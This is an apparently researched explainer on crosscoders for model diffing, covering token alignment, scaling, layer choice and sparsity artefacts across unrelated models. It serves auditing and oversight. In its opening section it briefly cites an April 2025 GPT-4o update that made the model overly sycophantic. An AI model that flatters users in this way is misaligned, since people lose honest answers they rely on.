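# Crosscoders for comparing models of different architectures and successive releases

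## What a crosscoder is and why unrelated models are harder to compare

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks. It breaks that activity into one shared list of features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept, and measures how much each feature contributes in each network. Researchers can then search the list for concepts that one language model represents and the other does not. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed the crosscoder in October 2024. The broader practice of comparing models' internals is called model diffing, after the diff programs that software developers use to compare two versions of a file.

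When a developer releases a new model, reviewers run evaluations on it, but an evaluation tests only for a risk that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares auditing a new model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, when a programmer with a diff tool would read only the 50 lines that changed. A diff for models would list what the new model represents that its predecessor, or a competitor's model, does not. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, mention OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model overly sycophantic. A diff against the earlier version might have flagged the change before release.

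### From activations to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The length of this vector is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. Crosscoders usually take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to.

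People can't read the meaning of a raw activation directly. The linear representation hypothesis says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, where each weight measures how strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model stores far more directions than its width has dimensions, which is possible if the directions are only nearly perpendicular and few are in use at a time. This would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things. Crosscoder results depend on both hypotheses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, treats the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples and notes that nobody has established superposition in large language models.

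The sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts the two hypotheses to work on a single model. An encoder E takes an activation x and computes a much longer list of numbers f, the feature activations. A decoder then rebuilds x as a sum in which every feature i contributes its own fixed direction dᵢ, scaled by fᵢ:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b and c are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty). The penalty leaves all but a few features at zero on any one token. Researchers then label a feature based on the passages where it fires most strongly, now usually with a language model's help.

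Training an SAE on each of two models and then matching up the dictionaries is unreliable because SAE training is erratic. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. So if a feature appears in model A's dictionary but not in model B's, B may lack the feature, or that training run may have missed it.

### One dictionary for two models

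Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* by matching features during training. They first addressed a single model, in which the same feature tends to persist through many layers and a separate SAE at each layer finds it again. A crosscoder reads all the layers together and gives such a feature one entry. The activations don't have to come from the same model. With two models, A and B, a crosscoder works as follows.

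1. Both models process the same text. For each token there is now a pair of activations, xᴬ from a chosen layer of A and xᴮ from a chosen layer of B. (If the models cut text into different tokens, an alignment step has to come first.)
2. Each model has its own encoder, Eᴬ or Eᴮ, which turns its activation into one number per feature. These are the pre-activations.
3. The crosscoder adds the two sets of pre-activations and applies ReLU. The result is a single sparse code that serves both models: f = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + b).
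4. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common code: xᴬ ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ + cᴬ and xᴮ ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ + cᴮ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken average the pre-activations where Lindsey and colleagues sum them, which changes only the scale. Every feature i therefore has one activation fᵢ and two decoder vectors, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. A crosscoder matches features across the two models by whether they fire on the same text. The two decoder vectors can point in different directions and even have different numbers of entries, because each belongs to its own model's activation space.

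The original training loss is

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where x̂ stands for a reconstruction, ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector and λ for the weight of the sparsity penalty. The sum of decoder lengths in the last term matters a good deal. Take a feature with decoder length 1 in A and suppose that it would help slightly in B, with a length of 0.1. The sum rises from 1 to 1.1. Had the penalty used the ordinary length of the two vectors joined end to end, √(1² + 0.1²), it would have risen only to about 1.005. The sum makes a faint presence in the second model expensive enough that training tends to remove it altogether, which sharpens the line between features of one model and features of both. Lindsey and colleagues note that the joined version reaches a better balance of sparsity and accuracy overall, and they suggest it for work in which model-specific features do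 not matter.

### Reading off the difference

Once training ends, the researcher looks for features that contribute to only one model. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, which Jiralerspong and Bricken take from Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If a feature's decoder vector has length 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, then R = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to A. A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, and a value near 0 marks a feature of B. In a standard crosscoder, R is only measured after training, since nothing in training enforces exclusivity, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also notes. Published thresholds are not always comparable, because not everyone divides by the sum. One variant, used for base and chat models, divides the difference of the lengths by the larger length and rescales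 the result to run from 0 to 1. The same feature scores about 0.94 on that scale, and a cut-off of 0.9 there corresponds to an R of about 0.83.

Lindsey and colleagues used the method to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, the network before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the further, much shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Of the crosscoder's one million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the relative norms formed three clear clusters: base only, shared and fine-tuned only. Some base-only features represented kinds of human-assistant exchanges that Claude's training discourages. Lindsey and colleagues said that they had hand-picked their examples and could not immediately make sense of most of the exclusive features.

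The three clusters turned out to be less informative than they looked. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. In Complete Shrinkage, a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, and the penalty pushes its base decoder vector to zero, as in the arithmetic above. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two "exclusive" features. One shared feature with decoder vectors dᴬ and dᴮ adds f(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) to the loss. Two separate features that fire on the same tokens, one for A alone and one for B alone, add f‖dᴬ‖ + f‖dᴮ‖, which is the same amount, so training can produce the pair even though the single shared feature is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical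 decoder directions.

As a remedy, they changed the sparsity rule to BatchTopK, which other researchers had developed for SAEs. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder ranks all feature activations after multiplying each by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 200, the value Jiralerspong and Bricken chose, it keeps 200,000 activations for a batch of 1,000 tokens; a difficult token may use more than 200 and an easy one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK puts no direct penalty on decoder length, which removes the pressure behind Complete Shrinkage. It also limits the number of active features, and two duplicates count twice toward that limit, while a single shared feature would count once.

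Minder and colleagues compared the two rules on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They tested each supposedly chat-only feature by fitting it to the base model's activations and measuring how much it explained. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. They then tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added the contributions of selected chat features to the base model's activations, fed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the predictions still were from the real chat model's. For BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most extreme relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens of a response, and the other half closed only 6%. For L1, a feature's relative norm did not predict how much it helped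 close the gap. This is good evidence for BatchTopK in the middle layers of small models that share a base, which is the setting they tested. It also casts doubt on the counts from Claude 3 Sonnet, which came from an L1 crosscoder. Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues could not distinguish a concept that fine-tuning had created from an old one that now activates in different contexts.

A norm only describes reconstruction, so researchers use steering to test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour. While the model generates text, they add a multiple of a direction v to the activations at one layer, replacing x with x + αv. A positive α amplifies whatever v represents, and a negative α suppresses it. For a crosscoder feature, v is dᵢᴬ in model A and dᵢᴮ in model B. For example, if suppressing a feature suspected of controlling censorship consistently makes the answers more candid,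 that is evidence of a causal link. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Steering can also disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

### What a fine-tuned copy gives for free

Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma were convenient subjects because in each case one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Such models normally split text into the same tokens, so their activations can be matched by position. They also have the same width and depth, so a researcher can compare layer 13 of one with layer 13 of the other. Most importantly, fine-tuning changes the internal directions very little. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two decoder vectors of each shared feature and found that nearly all pairs were closely aligned, though a few thousand had very low or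 negative correlations. They also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that an SAE trained on a base model mostly still works on the fine-tuned version.

The similarity between a base model and its fine-tuned version also makes simpler methods possible. A researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary SAE on the difference, or apply the base model's SAE, unchanged, to both models. The researcher can also reasonably expect a short list of differences, because fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training.

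Two models that began from separate random weights offer none of this. Their tokens, widths and depths may all differ, but engineering can deal with that. The more serious problem is that they don't share a set of directions. No operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give a network that computes the same thing. Even two training runs of the same architecture can therefore store the same concept in unrelated directions. This makes it meaningless to subtract their activations or to measure the angle between a feature's two decoder vectors, the check that reassured Lindsey and colleagues.

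A crosscoder can be applied to unrelated models because it can still compare their patterns of firing. The method then depends on the two models having independently learned similar concepts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that models with similar training data develop related representations, but *SharedSAE* (2026) describes the extent of this convergence as contested. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that models come to use similar algorithms and computational patterns, from a strong one, that the representations themselves converge, and they find the evidence for the strong claim fragile. If one model has a single feature where another has three finer ones, no exact match exists, and the crosscoder may learn an approximate one because its training objective favours features that serve both models.

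The word "exclusive" also has a weaker meaning when the models are unrelated. In a comparison of Llama, from the American company Meta, with Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen-exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for this concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but note that Llama may still have learned the concept well.

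### Three kinds of pair

Lindsey and colleagues pointed out from the start that crosscoders could compare any models, and they trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. From the decoder lengths they inferred that the early layers of all three had much in common, as did the late layers, while the middle layers of the smallest model differed from those of the two larger ones. This preliminary look at overall structure did not identify particular concepts that one model had and another lacked. Until Jiralerspong and Bricken's work of February 2026, published feature-by-feature comparisons of language models with crosscoders covered only base models and their fine-tuned versions. In September 2026, *SharedSAE* still described the crosscoder as the standard tool for comparing a model with its own fine-tune.

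How much of that experience carries over depends on how the two models are related. The easiest case is when the developer made one model by continuing to train the other. Examples are a base model and its chat version, two checkpoints from one training run, and, presumably, the GPT-4o update. The old directions largely survive, and methods that need little compute can still be used.

When a developer trains the next model in a line from scratch, its directions have no fixed relation to those of its predecessor, even if its name suggests an update. There is still some reason to expect similar concepts, because the developer may have kept the tokenizer and much of the training data. The width can also change between generations. Barez and colleagues give this difference in width as a reason to use crosscoders, since an ordinary SAE needs inputs of equal dimension.

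Models from different developers, such as Llama and Qwen, are likely to differ even in their tokenizers and data, and a reviewer has little basis for guessing how many differences to expect. However, models from different developers are sometimes closely related. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Jiralerspong and Bricken also examined, is a Qwen network that DeepSeek trained further, so it counts as an updated version when compared with Qwen's own models.

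## Pairing activations when tokenizers, widths and depths differ

A crosscoder only works if the two activations in each training pair come from the same piece of text. If model A's vector comes from one word and model B's from another, the features that reconstruct A's vector do little to reconstruct B's. A concept that both models have can then look exclusive to one of them.

Pairing activations is straightforward for a base model and its fine-tuned version. It was harder for Jiralerspong and Bricken, who compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Before training a crosscoder, they had to choose which tokens to pair, how to put both models' activations on one scale, which layers to compare and what text to use.

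### Matching tokens

Two tokenizers cut the same text in different places. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the example of "1989", which might be one token for model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", for model B. Their algorithm moves through both token sequences from the start and repeats these steps:

1. Skip any token without content, such as whitespace or a special token.
2. Turn the next token of each model back into text and compare the two. If they match, keep both activations and move on by one token in each sequence.
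3. If they differ, add the next token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again. Continue until the two windows contain the same text.
4. Keep the activation of the last token in each window, discard the others and start again after the windows.

In the example, B's text "198" is shorter than A's "1989", so the algorithm extends B's window to "198" + "9". The texts now match, so it pairs A's activation at "1989" with B's activation at "9" and discards B's activation at "198".

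It makes sense to keep the last token because these models process text from left to right. At "198", model B has not yet processed the final digit. Each model has processed the whole window only when it reaches the window's last token. Jiralerspong and Bricken say they hope that this one activation also carries the meaning of the whole window.

More is lost when each tokenizer splits the text at a point where the other doesn't. Suppose A splits "international" into "inter" + "national" and B splits it into "intern" + "ational". The algorithm has to extend A's window and then B's before it finds a match, so four activations become one pair.

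A window closes only when all the text since the last match is identical on both sides. If one character decodes differently in the two models, and the algorithm's text clean-up doesn't remove the difference, adding more tokens can't make the windows match. Both windows then grow to the end of the text, and the algorithm returns only the pairs it had already collected, so one odd quotation mark near the start of a long conversation can leave nearly all of it unpaired.

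### What the 99% success rate covers

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran the algorithm on 1,000 texts from their training mix for each pair of models. It reached the end of 99.2% of the texts for Llama and Qwen and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. The failures break down as follows, with some texts in several rows:

| | Llama / Qwen | GPT-OSS / DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Failed texts, out of 1,000 | 8 | 9 |
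| Chat text | 7 | 7 |
| Special characters | 6 | 8 |
| Non-standard quotation marks | 3 | 6 |
| Emoji | 1 | 4 |
| Partly or wholly in another language than English | 2 | 4 |

These counts are too small to support a comparison between the two pairs. Eight failures in a thousand would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The GPT-OSS tokenizer has 199,998 tokens and DeepSeek's has 151,643, and Jiralerspong and Bricken link the emoji failures to how the GPT-OSS tokenizer splits complex characters. They may be right, but the evidence is four texts against one. The failures are more clearly concentrated in chat, which accounts for 14 of the 17. If half of each sample was chat, as in the training data, about 1.4% of conversations and 0.2% to 0.4% of web texts failed.

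Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that losses on this scale don't prevent the discovery of important features, because similar content appears in texts that do align and 100 million pairs leave plenty of examples. This is convincing for common concepts, but less so for concepts tied to the kinds of text that fail to align, such as Korean conversation (two of the eight Llama/Qwen failures) or program output drawn with box characters (another two).

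The success rate also counts texts, not tokens, so a text can succeed even if the windows discarded many of its activations. The number discarded depends on the tokenizers, and those of Llama and Qwen are relatively easy to align. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how often two tokenizers produce the same token at the same position in the same text. The rate was 0.925 for the Llama and Qwen models they tested, which are slightly older releases, and below 0.23 for Google's Gemma against other families. A Gemma comparison might align just as many texts from start to finish but yield far fewer activation pairs per text.

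Two models can have different information even when their text matches exactly. The 2025 paper *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* deals with this problem in distillation, where a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. It gives the example of a model that reads "Hello" followed by the token "Worl". If its tokenizer has a token for "World", the model can learn that the next letter isn't "d", because the tokenizer would otherwise have used the longer token. A model with a different vocabulary doesn't get this information. Strictly speaking, two chunks of text are comparable only if their tokenization gives both models the same information about what comes next. A crosscoder can't distinguish this kind of difference from a conceptual one, so some of its exclusive features could be by-products of the tokenizers.

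The distillation method reduces the problem by multiplying each chunk's probability by the probability that a word boundary comes next. It can also drop chunks if the teacher assigns too low a probability to a boundary after them. The correction improved distillation substantially, and the filter helped slightly more. A crosscoder's alignment step could use the same filter.

### The missing control tokens

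The algorithm skips special tokens, including the control tokens of a chat template, which are fixed markers of where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Developers use different markers, so the algorithm can't pair them by comparing text.

In at least one model, much of the chat behaviour depends on activations at template tokens. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. They also ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own activations only at template tokens. The resulting predictions were as close to the real chat model's as those from adding the more chat-specific half of the features at every position, or slightly closer.

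This may overstate the problem for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's base model has had no chat training, so the template is an obvious place for it to differ from the chat version, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B have both learned to use one. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature that controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS, even though they left control tokens out of their pairs. But they could not have found a feature that fires only on the marker before a reply. A researcher could pair control tokens by role, for instance by matching each model's marker for the start of the assistant's turn, but would need to write a short list by hand for every pair of models.

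### Other ways to pair text

Most alternatives to window expansion come from work on other problems. Only one of the methods below has a published use with a crosscoder, and that was on two versions of the same model.

Gorbett and Jana pair each token of model A with the first token of model B that ends at the same character or later. Every token of A gets a partner, but in some pairs B has processed more text than A. If A splits "1989" into "198" and "9" while B keeps it as one token, both of A's tokens pair with B's single token, and in the first pair B has processed a digit that A hasn't. They use the pairs to fit a single affine map between two models, which may tolerate some bad pairs. In a crosscoder, the extra digit could show up as a feature of B.

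Another option is to average activations over matching spans of text. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* to find single neurons that respond alike in independently trained models. They divide the text at the byte positions where both tokenizers have a boundary and pool the activations within each span. Working in bytes should help with emoji, since a tokenizer may split one emoji's bytes across several tokens, none of which decodes to a readable character on its own. When they deliberately corrupted the alignment, the regular growth in matched neurons with model size disappeared. A similar check would be useful for crosscoders, because training one on scrambled pairs would show how many "shared" features appear even when the paired activations come from different text.

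Averaging, however, makes activations harder to reconstruct with a sparse dictionary. If each activation is a sum of a few features, the mean of three activations contains the features of all three tokens, and a feature present on only one of them appears at a third of its strength. The crosscoder then has to reconstruct a vector containing more features with the same limit on how many can be active.

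The size of the unit of text being compared also affects how similar two models look. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) used translated sentences to compare language models that had each learned a single language. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. The models scored 0.70 when activations were averaged over whole sentences, 0.76 when later tokens counted for more in that average, and only 0.36 when activations were averaged over matching words. Random pairings scored 0.15, 0.18 and 0.03 respectively, so all three scores reflect real correspondence. Part of the gap between the sentence and word scores probably comes from translation, because words in two languages correspond less neatly than sentences do. But averaging over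 a sentence also removes token-level detail that a crosscoder needs.

The coarsest choice is one vector per prompt. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes a crosscoder for base models and their preference-trained versions that uses only the activations at each prompt's final token, averaged over three neighbouring layers. Tokenizers were not an obstacle in that comparison. The approach would carry over to unrelated models, because each model has processed the whole prompt by the final token, however its tokenizer divides the text. But it would need far more text, because a 500-word prompt yields only one training example.

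*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) pairs activations in nearly the same way as Jiralerspong and Bricken. It greedily aligns chunks of identical text and has an optional loss that pulls one hidden state per chunk in the student towards the teacher's, using a learned projection to handle the difference in width. This loss was particularly useful in some cases where teacher and student shared an architecture, which is only weak evidence that it would help when their architectures differ.

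*Swarm Telepathy* (2026) presents a method for passing one model's cached internal state to another without pairing their tokens. Each token of the receiving model can attend to every token of the sending model whose text ends no later than its own. The paper criticises an earlier alignment scheme for dropping tokens, and possibly information, where tokenizers disagree, and the same criticism applies to window expansion. But a crosscoder needs one vector from each model per example, so it could use this approach only with an extra trained component in front of the dictionary.

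### Widths and scale

Unequal widths cause little trouble, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. In the GPT-OSS comparison, one model's activations have 2,880 entries and the other's have 4,096. The dictionary has 131,072 features, which is 32 times the larger width, and a standard crosscoder of this size has about 1.8 billion weights.

Differences in activation length between the models can distort both training and the relative decoder norm, R. Suppose that a typical activation has length 20 in model A and 200 in model B. A 10% error then contributes 100 times as much to the squared loss in B as in A, so training would mostly reduce B's error. A feature that matters equally to both models would also need a decoder vector ten times as long in B, so R would be 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09, and the feature would look specific to B. Minder and colleagues saw a mild version of this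 with Gemma, where longer activations in the chat model shifted the whole distribution of relative norms towards "chat-only".

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale each model's activations so that the median length equals

√((d₁ + d₂) / 2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two widths. For GPT-OSS and DeepSeek this gives √((2,880 + 4,096) / 2) = √3,488 ≈ 59.1. With the invented lengths above, A's activations would be multiplied by about 2.95 and B's by about 0.295. For Llama and Qwen, both 4,096 wide, the target is 64.

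The formula gives both models a common target length, a compromise between the square roots of their widths, 53.7 for GPT-OSS and 64 for DeepSeek. These are natural targets because a vector with d entries of typical size 1 has length √d. Scaling each model's activations to its own target would make the squared lengths 2,880 and 4,096, giving the wider model 42% more weight in the loss. A common target removes that advantage, but it equalises only the typical length. If much of one model's activation is an offset that barely changes from token to token, the decoder's bias absorbs it, and the part that varies is still smaller than in the other model.

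A few activations are so long that rescaling doesn't help. Some Qwen activations are up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. A vector ten times as long has a hundred times the squared length, so a single one could make up almost 5% of the total squared length in a batch of 2,048 otherwise typical vectors. At each training step, Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude from the loss any activation more than twice the batch's median length. This simple rule is probably necessary, but it means the crosscoder learns nothing from unusually long activations, whatever the reason for their length.

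### Which layers to compare

Both comparisons use one layer from the middle of each model. For the second pair, Jiralerspong and Bricken report using layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 12 is halfway through. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, so layer 16 is 44% of the way through.

A gap of this size is probably tolerable, because layers in different models correspond only loosely anyway. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) tests this correspondence with nearest neighbours. For a given text, the method finds the other texts whose activations are closest at a certain layer, then checks whether a layer of another model gives a similar list. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (31% of the way through its 32 layers) resembles layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (48%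 of the way through its 42), and layer 30 (94%) resembles layer 40 (95%). Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the best match for a layer may be at a quite different relative depth.

Gorbett and Jana fitted an affine map between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths. They tested it on multiple-choice questions by sending the mapped activation directly to the other model's output head, skipping any layers in between. Accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. At the last layer it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% in the other direction. They conclude that linear compatibility between models is confined to the final layers. But a middle-layer activation isn't ready for the output head even in its own model, so the zeros don't show that the middle layers fail to correspond. Tests that steer one model with directions taken from another are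 better evidence of whether they do.

A poor match between layers could produce false differences. Suppose both models have a feature for copyrighted text, but it forms by layer 10 in GPT-OSS and not until layer 20 in the DeepSeek model. A crosscoder trained on layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model would find the feature only in GPT-OSS. One remedy is to train on several layers of each model at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their preliminary comparison of three model sizes. But each added layer needs its own encoder and decoder, and there are more activations to store.

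Some researchers avoid the problem by training the models themselves, which isn't an option for anyone auditing a released model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer networks of different design on the same data and compared the third layer of each. They describe no token-alignment step, presumably because the two networks shared a tokenizer.

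### Text and computing cost

The training text limits what a comparison can find, since a crosscoder can't learn a feature for something that never appears in it. Jiralerspong and Bricken drew half of their text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages for pretraining, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They collected 100 million aligned pairs from this text. Training took 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each, or 204.8 million in total, so each pair was used about twice. A concept that appears on one token in a million would have about 100 examples in the data.

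Web pages and ordinary chats are a fair choice for a general audit, but they probably contain little of the long reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model write before they answer. Other chatbots also wrote the replies in the chats, so a behavior that a model shows only when generating its own text may hardly appear in the activation pairs.

Two further settings help the crosscoder use its whole dictionary. The number of features allowed per token starts at 1,000 and falls to 200 over the first 5,000 training steps, which gives features time to form before the limit tightens. Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and an additional loss term trains dead features on what the active ones fail to reconstruct.

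The method needs a modest amount of computing by the standards of AI development. Collecting the activations took three Nvidia H100 processors about 24 hours for each pair of models, and training took one H100 about 24 hours for each crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken report five crosscoders in their final experiments, which makes roughly 264 processor-hours, excluding preliminary runs. Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per number, 100 million pairs from GPT-OSS and DeepSeek fill about 1.4 terabytes. Explaining and checking the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus per experiment, or almost four for each feature in the dictionary.

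## Why a shared dictionary misses differences, and the designs that respond

Even with well-paired activations, a crosscoder can miss real differences between two models. It has room for far fewer features than a large model has concepts, and its training loss adds the two models' reconstruction errors. A feature that both models can use lowers both errors, so it tends to reduce the loss more than a feature that only one can use. Training therefore tends to fill the dictionary with shared features, and some differences may never get a feature.

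### Two errors against one

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues base their argument on a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. Suppose that a feature lowers the squared error by b and adds c to the sparsity penalty for each model it serves. An exclusive feature improves the loss by b − c. A feature shared by two models improves it by 2b − 2c, exactly twice as much, because the penalty sums the two decoder lengths. This would do no harm in a dictionary of unlimited size, which would have room for every feature with b greater than c, but in a limited one the features that improve the loss most crowd out the rest.

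The imbalance remains with BatchTopK. As Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a shared feature reduces the error for both models and uses only one dictionary slot. It also takes only one of the places that BatchTopK allows per token. The ranking rule that Minder and colleagues use favors shared features even more, because it counts both decoder lengths. If each decoder vector has length 1, a shared feature with an activation of 1 can remove 1 from each model's squared error, or 2 in total. An exclusive feature needs an activation of √2, about 1.41, to remove as much error, but it needs an activation of 2 to rank as high.

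For example, suppose the dictionary has room for three features and the two models have five concepts between them. Both models represent dates, computer code and recipes, but only model A represents chess openings and chess endgames. Whenever a concept appears, it adds a vector of length 1 to the activation of each model that has it. No two concepts appear on the same token, and a feature that matches a concept exactly removes all of that concept's squared error.

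| Concept (invented) | Models that have it | Tokens per 10,000 | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | A and B | 40 | 80 |
| Code | A and B | 30 | 60 |
| Recipes | A and B | 16 | 32 |
| Chess openings | A | 30 | 30 |
| Chess endgames | A | 30 | 30 |

Dates and code are the top two. If each feature must stand for one concept, recipes rank third, ahead of chess openings by 32 to 30, even though chess openings appear almost twice as often.

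But nothing forces a feature to stand for one concept. The two chess concepts are related, so let their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, and let all the other directions be perpendicular. A single feature pointing halfway between the two removes 70% of the squared error on either one, which comes to 0.7 × 60 = 42. That beats recipes. A's chess concepts get into the dictionary, but only as a blend that fires on 60 tokens in 10,000 and doesn't distinguish an opening from an endgame. (The blend depends on the overlap. Had the two directions also been perpendicular, it would have removed only 30, and recipes would have kept the place.)

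### Exclusive features that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only for helpfulness, both small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. Features with a relative decoder norm above 0.95 or below 0.05 fired about ten times as often as shared features. Some were easy to interpret, but many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

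To find out why, they built a toy model that generates activations for two simulated models from a known list of concepts. In one run, the list had 300 shared concepts and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and the crosscoder had 4,096 features. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. In another run, there were 700 concepts, 100 of them exclusive to each model, and only 1,024 features, and the exclusive features fired more often. The second dictionary was still larger than the list of concepts, so the effect seems to begin before the crosscoder runs out of features. Features are much scarcer relative to concepts in real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest dictionaries come nowhere close to capturing everything a model represents.

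The toy model is good evidence that competition makes exclusive features fire more often. The claim that competition also makes them mix concepts is an inference, although a natural one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that an exclusive feature has to encode more information to be worth including in the dictionary.

The competition argument predicts the results of a control experiment by Dumas and colleagues. In their BatchTopK crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the chat-specific features again fired more often than the shared ones. They then trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone, where a feature gains no advantage from helping to reconstruct a second model's activations. In that dictionary, the chat-specific features fired about as often as the others, and there were many more of them.

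Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. It closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. They question whether crosscoders should be the default for comparing a base model with its chat version. Subtraction doesn't work for unrelated models, so researchers who compare them have to reduce the bias within the crosscoder.

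### Shared features that look exclusive

An L1 crosscoder also reports false differences. Two artefacts, Complete Shrinkage (a lost decoder vector) and Latent Decoupling (a split feature), make it count shared concepts as differences. Because it can both miss real differences and report false ones, the number of exclusive features it finds is a poor measure of how different the models are.

Minder and colleagues detect the false ones with a method they call latent scaling. Take a feature i that appears to belong only to a chat model A. Latent scaling finds the multiple β of the feature's contribution that best fits the activations of the base model B:

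β_B = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β fᵢdᵢᴬ − xᴮ‖²

where the sum runs over tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares fit, and its solution needs no further training:

β_B = Σ fᵢ (dᵢᴬ · xᴮ) / (‖dᵢᴬ‖² Σ fᵢ²)

Fitting the same contribution to A's own activations gives β_A, and the ratio ν = β_B / β_A measures how far the feature is present in B. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to A, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For example, if the fits give 0.2 for the base model and 0.8 for the chat model, ν is 0.25. The comparison with β_A is necessary because even a new feature may fit the base model slightly, through its correlation with other features.

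The ratio alone can't distinguish the two artefacts, so Minder and colleagues also compute it separately on two parts of the activation, the crosscoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. After Complete Shrinkage, the concept is still in the base model's activation but no feature reconstructs it, so it appears in the error. After Latent Decoupling, another feature reconstructs the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 on the error and below 0.5 on the reconstruction.

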